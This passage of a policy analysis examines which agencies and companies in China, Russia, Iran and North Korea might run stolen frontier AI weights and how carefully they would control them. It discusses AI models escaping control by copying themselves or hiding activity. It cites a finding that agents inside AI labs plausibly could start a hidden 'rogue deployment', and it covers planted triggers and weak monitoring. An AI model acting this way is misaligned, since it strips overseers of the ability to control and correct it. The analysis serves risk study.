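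China's diplomatic positions commit it to few specific controls. In 2018 it supported a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them so narrowly that a weapon people could switch off would not count. Its 2021 position paper called for military AI to remain under human control. In 2024 it declined to endorse a blueprint on responsible military AI that about 60 countries backed in Seoul. Its 2025 arms control white paper mentions the danger of combining AI with dual-use chemicals, but AI Safety in China notes that the white paper does not address AI's other links to weapons of mass destruction, or cyber misuse.

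The clearest promise came in November 2024, when Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A stolen model could help choose targets, analyze warnings of an attack or write software for the nuclear forces without breaking that promise.

### The security services

The MSS often warns the public about AI. In August 2025, it claimed on social media that training data containing just 0.01% false text could increase a model's harmful output by 11.2%. It has also warned about hidden access points in foreign technology. Safety and security are usually the same word in Mandarin, as Webster points out, and the MSS's warnings are mostly about security in the narrow sense of spies, leaks and sabotage. They suggest that the ministry would take the risk of a planted trap seriously, but give less indication of whether it would worry that a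 model might act on goals nobody had planted.

The security services have access to people who know about AI safety. Shanghai AI Laboratory's director chairs a national group on AI safety standards, which first met in March 2026. According to AI Safety in China, the group's vice-chairs include officials from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, the MSS's technical arm. An MSS bureau that wanted advice on testing a stolen model could therefore probably find it within the ministry, though having one official on the committee doesn't show that the center has tested a frontier model.

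Very little is public about the MSS's use of AI. The New York Times reported in 2023, citing internal memos, that MSS officers wanted a system to compile instant dossiers on people of interest around the embassies in Beijing. The report does not show what controls the ministry would put on such a system, and outsiders have not been able to test any model that the MSS runs.

Hacking campaigns provide indirect evidence of safety practice. *Red Lines* mentions a likely Chinese group that used Anthropic's model to run an almost fully automated series of intrusions. Anthropic detected the campaign in 2025 and attributed it to a state-sponsored group, but did not say which agency was responsible. The hackers were willing to let an AI agent work on other people's networks with little human involvement. They may have been less cautious because the model was running on somebody else's servers, and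 a service with its own stolen copy might watch it more closely.

### Would the recipient or the secrecy matter more?

The usual argument for choosing a company is its engineers' experience with hijacked agents, broken safeguards and models that cheat on their tasks. An intelligence bureau could get some of that experience by borrowing a dozen engineers, but they would work for officers who could overrule them. People at AI companies have also seen new releases embarrass their makers, while officers in a hacking unit are used to judging a tool by whether it gets them into a network.

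However, some of a company's caution comes from outside pressure, because customers complain, researchers publish jailbreaks and regulators can block a launch. A company running a stolen model under military orders would lose that pressure. It also couldn't publish results, invite outside testers or ask the model's original developer about strange behavior. The Mayak plutonium plant shows how dangerous such isolation can be even when capable scientists are in charge. Production targets that no outsider could question seem to have caused most of the harm there.

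An American example supports the same conclusion. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about the company's possible role in a strike during the US campaign against Iran and admitted that he did not know how the military had used its system. If even the company with the best grade in the index did not know how an army had used its model, a Chinese company that handed a stolen model to the PLA would probably know less, and would have more reason not to ask.

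A company working in secret would probably still train its model to resist hijacking, write sound code and report its results honestly, because any operator wants these things. It might not train the model to refuse to help with cyberattacks or weapons, because a state operator may want that help. Concordia AI found that frontier models' safeguards against misuse are improving, but those are the safeguards a secret operator would be most likely to remove, so the finding is less reassuring about secret use.

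The restraints on what people do with the model probably depend more on secrecy and the operator's orders than on which organization operates it. The choice of organization matters more for technical competence, which affects how soon anyone would notice that something was wrong. This conclusion rests on weak evidence about the army and almost none about the MSS. If the MSS turned out to have a strong testing team, the company's main advantage would shrink further.

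### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means people use a model to do harm. Loss of control means a model acts against its operators' intentions, for example by copying itself or hiding its activity, and they can't stop it. An organization can be good at preventing one and bad at preventing the other. The table gives rough judgments for four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Harmful use by people | Risk of losing control |
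| --- | --- | --- |
| Sealed MSS team reading stolen files offline | Spying is the purpose, but few people have access | Fairly low, if the isolation holds |
| MSS or PLA hackers running the model on live networks | Highest, because attacks are the purpose | High, because the model has a way out |
| State laboratory testing the model offline | Low | Low, and the staff know what to look for |
| AI company running thousands of copies for research | Lower at first, but results can reach the army | Potentially the highest, because the model helps build its successors |

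A small military or intelligence installation can be safer than a company's if the main worry is loss of control. A model running on about 100 chips in a locked room with no outside connection has few opportunities to escape human control, even if the officers in charge don't understand it well. A company doing AI research has to give the model much more access, including to the company's code, training data and large numbers of chips. With thousands of copies running, it would be harder to notice one doing something other than its assigned work.

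Having good engineers doesn't remove this problem. METR, an American organization that tests AI, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for an investigation described in its *Progress Report* (2026). It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. A Chinese company running a stolen copy of one of these models on unfamiliar chips, with newly written monitoring software, would probably find such agents harder to detect than the model's developer would.

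Isolation is also hard to maintain once the model proves useful. Hackers could have it look for software flaws offline and carry the results to another machine by hand, but that would be slow, and the model couldn't respond to what it found inside a target's network. A unit under pressure to produce intelligence would be tempted to connect the model directly, and the officers deciding whether that was safe might be the ones waiting for the results.

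## Where would the weights go in Russia, Iran or North Korea?

Russia, Iran and North Korea have hackers who can steal from well-defended organizations, but none of these countries has an AI industry like China's. China has about a dozen organizations that could use a stolen frontier model, while Russia has perhaps three or four, the strongest of which is a bank. In Iran and North Korea, the spies who stole the model might have to run it themselves on smuggled chips or look for help abroad.

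### Russia

Three Russian services run skilled hacking groups that could steal the weights: the GRU (military intelligence), the SVR (foreign intelligence) and the FSB (mainly domestic security). Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) reports that Pawn Storm, a group that Western governments attribute to the GRU, began the year by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft Office. The SVR probably has the broadest interest in foreign technology, since a 1996 law lists support for Russia's scientific and technical progress among its tasks. In early 2024 Microsoft said that hackers it associates with the SVR had read senior executives' emails and then reached some of the company's source code.

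Sber, Russia's largest bank, is the most obvious host. The state owns just over half of it, and in 2019 the government chose it to lead national work on AI. Sber develops the GigaChat models, and in November 2025 it published the weights of a version with 702 billion parameters. A company that can train and run a model of that size could probably get a stolen one working.

Yandex, best known for its search engine and taxis, has similar skills. The state doesn't own Yandex but has a lot of influence over it. In 2019 Yandex gave the power to block sales of large stakes to a foundation whose board included people from leading state universities. In 2024 its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to Russian investors for about $5.4 billion, and the deal needed government approval. Russian law also lets the FSB demand data on Yandex's users.

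The other two candidates, Rostec and the Kurchatov Institute, have better access to secrets than to AI engineers, so both would probably need to borrow people from Sber or Yandex to run a frontier model. Rostec, a state corporation that owns hundreds of defense companies, could use the model to design weapons. The Kurchatov Institute, which began as a laboratory of the Soviet atomic project, has physicists and a computing center. It also has political connections, since its president, Mikhail Kovalchuk, is the brother of one of Vladimir Putin's closest associates.

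Nobody outside Russia has a reliable count of its AI chips. The best figures are from before February 2022, when the United States and its allies restricted exports after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. At that time, Yandex's three supercomputers had nearly 3,800 Nvidia A100s, and Sber's newest machine had about 800. A former South Korean diplomat cited by The Moscow Times (2025) said Russia still relies heavily on imports for such chips. Some still reach Russia despite the restrictions. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent 1,111 advanced Dell servers, worth about $300 million, to Russia in five months. If each held eight AI chips, that would be almost 8,900, more than twice Yandex's known total. The buyers were trading companies, so we don't know who uses the servers.

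Those chips would be enough to run thousands of copies of a stolen model, but hardly enough for a large AI research program. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the combined American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier AI at about 90%. Russia shares the remaining tenth with every other country. It has also lost engineers. Its digital development minister said about 100,000 IT specialists left the country in 2022, and Yandex's former parent company kept some of its best cloud computing staff when it sold the Russian business.

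The Soviet Union had a commission that matched stolen technology to the ministry that had ordered it, but modern Russia has no publicly known equivalent. Smuggling cases offer some evidence of who uses illegally obtained technology there. In 2012 American prosecutors charged Alexander Fishenko, who ran an electronics export company in Houston, with supplying chips to Russian military and intelligence agencies. Investigators had found a letter in which an FSB laboratory complained that some of the chips were faulty and demanded replacements. Fishenko pleaded guilty in 2015. The FSB was therefore an end user and had its own engineers to test the technology.

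Russian hackers have also used AI without hosting it. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* cites the Russia-aligned malware LAMEHUG as an example of the first practical use of language models inside malware. Ukrainian investigators tentatively attributed LAMEHUG to the GRU's hackers. They found that it sent requests to an Alibaba model through Hugging Face's service, then ran the commands it got back. The hackers didn't need any AI chips, but Hugging Face could have cut them off at any time.

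If Russia wanted a stolen model for hacking, the service that stole it would probably run it on a small installation. Sber looks more likely than Yandex to run anything larger. The state controls Sber and has already put it in charge of AI, though Sber may not have more chips than Yandex. The FSB could place officers there more easily than the GRU could, because supervising companies inside Russia is part of the FSB's job.

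Sber and Yandex have signed a Russian code of AI ethics, and Sber has published a list of security threats to AI systems. Outside researchers have tested the two companies' models far less than Chinese ones, so we can't tell how well either company finds dangerous behavior. The services' record is more worrying, because the makers of LAMEHUG let a model write commands that ran on victims' computers without anyone reading them first. In December 2024, Russia, Belarus and North Korea cast the only votes against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. That vote concerned diplomacy more than laboratory practice, but it suggests little interest in outside limits on military AI.

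### Iran

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army, and its intelligence ministry both run hacking groups. American agencies consider the group MuddyWater, also called Earth Vetala, part of the intelligence ministry. Trend Micro reports that this group was scanning for a flaw in Ivanti software within days of its disclosure. Both organizations also use contractors. One contractor, the Mabna Institute, is the best public example of how stolen knowledge moves around Iran.

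Two Iranians founded the Mabna Institute in about 2013 to help universities and research organizations steal access to foreign scientific literature. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2018 announcement, *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*, Mabna's hackers targeted more than 100,000 professors' accounts and got into about 8,000 of them. They took around 31.5 terabytes of papers, theses, electronic books and other data, roughly twelve times the size of the model file stolen in the scenario *AI 2027*. Prosecutors say Mabna ran the university campaign for Iran's Revolutionary Guards and also worked for other government bodies and universities.

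Mabna's hackers allegedly also sold the stolen material through two websites. Megapaper sold copies of stolen papers to customers in Iran, including public universities. Gigapaper sold access to professors' hacked accounts, which customers could use to search foreign university libraries. A contractor with stolen weights could likewise sell copies of the model, or keep the only copy and charge people to use it. Charging for use would be better business, because a customer with its own copy would have no reason to pay again.

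In August 2026 prosecutors announced a new indictment with eight more defendants. The U.S. Department of Justice's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026) adds allegations of more attacks on companies and government bodies, and of the hacking of the television company HBO. One of the added defendants, Behzad Mesri, already faced charges of trying to extort about $6 million from HBO. If the charges are true, the Guards relied on people who also stole for themselves, and such people might well keep a copy of any weights they stole. No court has tested the accusations, and neither announcement identifies a laboratory or weapons program that used a stolen paper.

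An earlier case involved software, which is more like weights because the recipient can run it. In 2017 American prosecutors accused two Iranians of stealing a Vermont company's program for designing projectiles, from bullets to guided artillery shells. They said one of the men sold the software to Iranian universities, military bodies and government bodies. In both cases the middlemen treated universities and the armed forces as customers for the same stolen goods.

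In Iran, universities are also the most plausible hosts. In March 2025 the government presented a prototype of a national AI platform that researchers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran had helped develop, and said it would work without access to the global internet. Amirkabir University of Technology, also in Tehran, runs one of the country's best-known supercomputers. Iran created a national AI organization in 2024, but politicians have since disagreed about its status, and it has little computing power of its own.

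Sanctions prevent Iran from buying advanced AI chips legally, though Iranian buyers have long obtained American electronics through traders in the Gulf. War has also made large data centers risky. During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, and the Iranian government cut off most internet access for several days. A hacking group called Predatory Sparrow said it had destroyed data at Bank Sepah, which has close ties to the military. UN sanctions returned that September, and the United States fought another campaign against Iran in 2026. There is no reliable public count of the AI chips Iran had before the fighting or has left.

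These conditions favor a small installation that the Guards could hide. About a hundred chips need only a room, cooling and roughly as much electricity as a hundred homes use. They would fit in a basement or one of the tunnels where Iran keeps missiles, whereas a building with 10,000 chips would be easy to find and bomb. Hiding the machines would not guarantee secrecy. Israeli agents took half a ton of nuclear files from a Tehran warehouse in 2018.

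The most likely operator is therefore a unit of the Revolutionary Guards with engineers borrowed from a university. The intelligence ministry could run the model the same way if its own hackers stole it first, but the Guards have more money, more sites and closer ties to the weapons programs. A university might run the model on campus for research, but each student or visitor who noticed the machines would make discovery more likely.

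Little is publicly known about how Iran would control a powerful model. In 2025 a UN fact-finding mission reported that Amirkabir University had installed facial recognition at its gate to enforce the rules on women's headscarves. A university that uses AI to police its own students probably wouldn't stop the state from using a stolen model for surveillance. Iran also publishes no safety tests comparable to those of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Fear of sabotage is the strongest reason to expect caution. In about 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked centrifuges at Natanz, so Iranian engineers know that hidden instructions in foreign software can destroy equipment.

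### North Korea

The Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), a military intelligence agency, runs most of North Korea's best-known hacking groups. Google Cloud links Andariel and Kimsuky to the RGB, and APT37 to North Korea's Ministry of State Security. It links the country's overseas IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names, to the ruling Workers' Party. Most of these workers just earn money for the state, but 38 North, a research program on North Korea, reports in *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) that some may steal their employers' technology. They also look for jobs in AI. On the day one of them interviewed with an AI-focused organization, about 20 other companies showed interest in hiring him for AI work.

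The operator might depend on whether a hacker or an IT worker stole the weights. Hackers at the RGB would presumably deliver them to their own agency, but an IT worker might answer to somebody else. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *North Korea steps up on several fronts* describes two IT companies, one in China and one in Russia, whose North Korean managers have close links to the Munitions Industry Department, which develops ballistic missiles. A worker from such a company who copied a model could take it to the missile program before the RGB knew about it.

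The best evidence on where stolen technology goes is the July 2024 US case against Rim Jong Hyok, an alleged member of Andariel. The Justice Department's *North Korean Government Hacker Charged for Involvement in Ransomware Attacks* says the group locked American hospitals' computer files and demanded payment to restore them. It laundered the ransoms through Hong Kong, and in at least one case someone withdrew the cash in China, next to a bridge to North Korea. Andariel used the money to rent servers, from which it attacked defense contractors, US Air Force bases and a Chinese energy company.

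CISA's *North Korea Cyber Group Conducts Global Espionage Campaign* (2024), a joint advisory published the same day, lists what Andariel was looking for, including information on submarines, missiles, fighter aircraft and uranium enrichment. The American, British and South Korean agencies that issued it conclude from this that one of the group's main jobs is to serve North Korea's nuclear and defense programs. No order from a weapons laboratory has been published, so this is an inference from targets, like Jensen's about Chinese hackers. It is more convincing here because North Korea has so few organizations that could use such information. Andariel may have obtained less useful material than it wanted. According to the Justice Department, the terabytes it stole included old information on military aircraft and limited information on uranium processing.

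The RGB may not need to pass stolen weights to a weapons laboratory. Daily NK, a Seoul-based news site with sources inside North Korea, reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had ordered a new hacking research institute, Research Center 227, under the RGB. The report relied on one anonymous source, so the center's size and even its existence are uncertain. In 38 North's view, such centers combine skills learned abroad with domestic research. The site also notes that they are reportedly being built near universities that train computer specialists.

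There is better evidence that the RGB's hackers already run AI models. Irish Examiner's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* reports that the South Korean security company Genians found Ollama, GPT4All and Msty set up on infrastructure it linked to Kimsuky, along with software that lets a model search documents. The three programs are tools for running models, mostly small ones on ordinary computers, though The Next Web's *North Korea’s hackers are building their own AI tools* calls them open models. Kimsuky may therefore be both a collector and a small-scale operator, but running a frontier model across dozens of chips is much harder.

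North Korea's universities could help operate stolen weights. Kim Il Sung University and a Pyongyang software company built Fountain of Wisdom, apparently the country's first AI chatbot, and exhibited it in October 2026. According to Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026), 38 North thinks it probably runs on an American or Chinese open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. The government also has an AI research institute under its Ministry of Information Industry. 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) says rivalry and poor cooperation between agencies had earlier held back the country's digital projects. A unit of the Reconnaissance General Bureau might therefore prefer recruiting graduates to sharing a stolen model with another ministry.

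Chips are North Korea's biggest obstacle. In 2024, Daily NK described laboratories at Kim Il Sung University that used GTX 980s, gaming cards from 2014 with four gigabytes of memory each. *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities*, an NK News article on a South Korean institute's findings, suggests the country still depends on old hardware. But a source in China told Daily NK in January 2026 that traders were smuggling in top graphics chips, mainly for powerful agencies that oversee hacking teams or military research.

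North Korea can afford a small installation. The FBI blames it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, several hundred times what a hundred AI chips cost. Smuggling in the chips and keeping them running would be harder than paying for them. If the smuggling report is right, the agencies that steal also get the hardware first, which makes the RGB the most likely operator.

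North Korea's visible safety measures protect the government. Its chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, appears to screen questions before they reach the model, and an on-screen notice forbids social and political ones. It also warns users that they are "fully responsible" for the consequences (Morales, 2026, *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot*). The developers therefore know how to put a filter in front of a model and could use one to keep analysts away from forbidden topics, but the filter would not stop a model from misleading its operators.

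The joint advisory describes the frequent typing mistakes in Andariel's commands as a sign that its members improvise instead of following a playbook. The group was also willing to disrupt hospitals to pay for its spying. A unit like this would probably connect a stolen model to live networks as soon as doing so seemed useful.

### How the three differ from China

The table gives rough judgments for a theft by each country's main collectors.

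| Country | Main collectors | Best-equipped hosts | Likeliest operator | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | MSS, PLA | AI companies, telecom groups, military universities | Depends on the purpose | Choosing among rivals |
| Russia | GRU, SVR, FSB | Sber, Yandex | A spy service for hacking, Sber for larger work | Too few chips and engineers |
| Iran | Revolutionary Guards, intelligence ministry | Universities | Revolutionary Guards with borrowed engineers | Sanctions and the risk of attack |
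| North Korea | RGB, overseas IT workers | RGB units, Kim Il Sung University | RGB | Very few modern chips |

The main reason for Chinese spies to hand stolen weights to a company is AI research. That motive is weaker in Russia and hardly exists in Iran or North Korea. No organization there could run hundreds of thousands of copies of the model or use the results to train a competitive one. The other uses are mostly hacking, reading stolen files and helping weapons designers, and the service that stole the model could do much of this itself.

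Instead of stealing a model, these states could also download an open-weight one such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. But Woodward and Rogoyski describe an American and British test in which models had to turn 41 recent flaws in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved full control, whereas the best closed models did in about 20 cases. A stolen model could therefore still be very useful to hackers.

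Scarce chips would rule out the kind of huge research effort in which losing control of the model is most likely. But an operator with barely enough chips to run the stolen model has none to spare for a second model to monitor it, and officers who must choose between more hacking and more monitoring would probably choose hacking.

A state could also get around the shortage by renting computers abroad. Data Center Dynamics reported that the Stimson Center, the Washington think tank that runs 38 North, had warned that North Korea could use shell companies to rent cloud computing for military AI. The Stimson Center didn't accuse any provider. Andariel has already rented ordinary servers to launch attacks, but a large group of AI chips costs far more and attracts more questions. The cloud provider's staff might also find out where the weights came from.

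### Could a state pass the weights to an ally?

No public evidence shows that Russia, Iran, North Korea or China has given stolen AI weights to another state, so any account of such a deal is speculation. Stolen technology has passed between states before. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company that worked for the uranium-enrichment firm Urenco. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya also received plans for a nuclear weapon, apparently Chinese, that had come through Pakistan. Libya never enriched uranium with the equipment because it had too few people who could make it work. A state that received weights but lacked engineers and chips might also be unable to use them.

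More recently, Iran sold Russia its Shahed attack drones and then helped it build them in a factory in Tatarstan. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence chief said Russia had agreed to help North Korea make such drones. If he was right, the design went from Iran to Russia to North Korea in about three years. Weights would be much easier to send, since they fit on a few drives.

The three countries could trade stolen weights for things they need more. North Korea has skilled thieves and few chips, so it might offer Russia or China a copy for computing time, oil or weapons technology. Russia could send China a copy and ask for chips. Putin ordered his government and Sber at the end of 2024 to work more closely with China on AI, so the companies and officials already have reason to meet. Sokolin (2026), in *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*, describes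 a similar but smaller opening for cooperation between North Korea and Russia. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) examines the academic ties North Korea has abroad despite a 2016 UN ban on scientific cooperation with it. Joint research could hide a transfer, though none of this shows that anyone has planned one.

China has the least to gain from giving a model away. It would risk American retaliation for whatever the recipient did, and it couldn't take the copy back. It could instead let an ally's officers send questions to a model in a Chinese data center, and cut off their access if they misused it. But the Revolutionary Guards or the GRU might be as unwilling to show China their questions as the PLA would be to show its own to the MSS.

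A recipient would also have to worry that the original developer or the state that passed on the model had planted something in it. Russia might accept that risk for a model it could test at Sber. Iran and North Korea have fewer specialists who could look for hidden triggers, so they would have to trust the supplying state more than Russia would.

North Korea might try to steal the weights from an ally rather than wait to be given them. The Estonian service says North Korean diplomats gather intelligence even in Russia and China, and that AI is among the technologies they want. The first state to steal a frontier model would have to guard it from allies as well as enemies, probably with weaker security than that of the American company it stole from.
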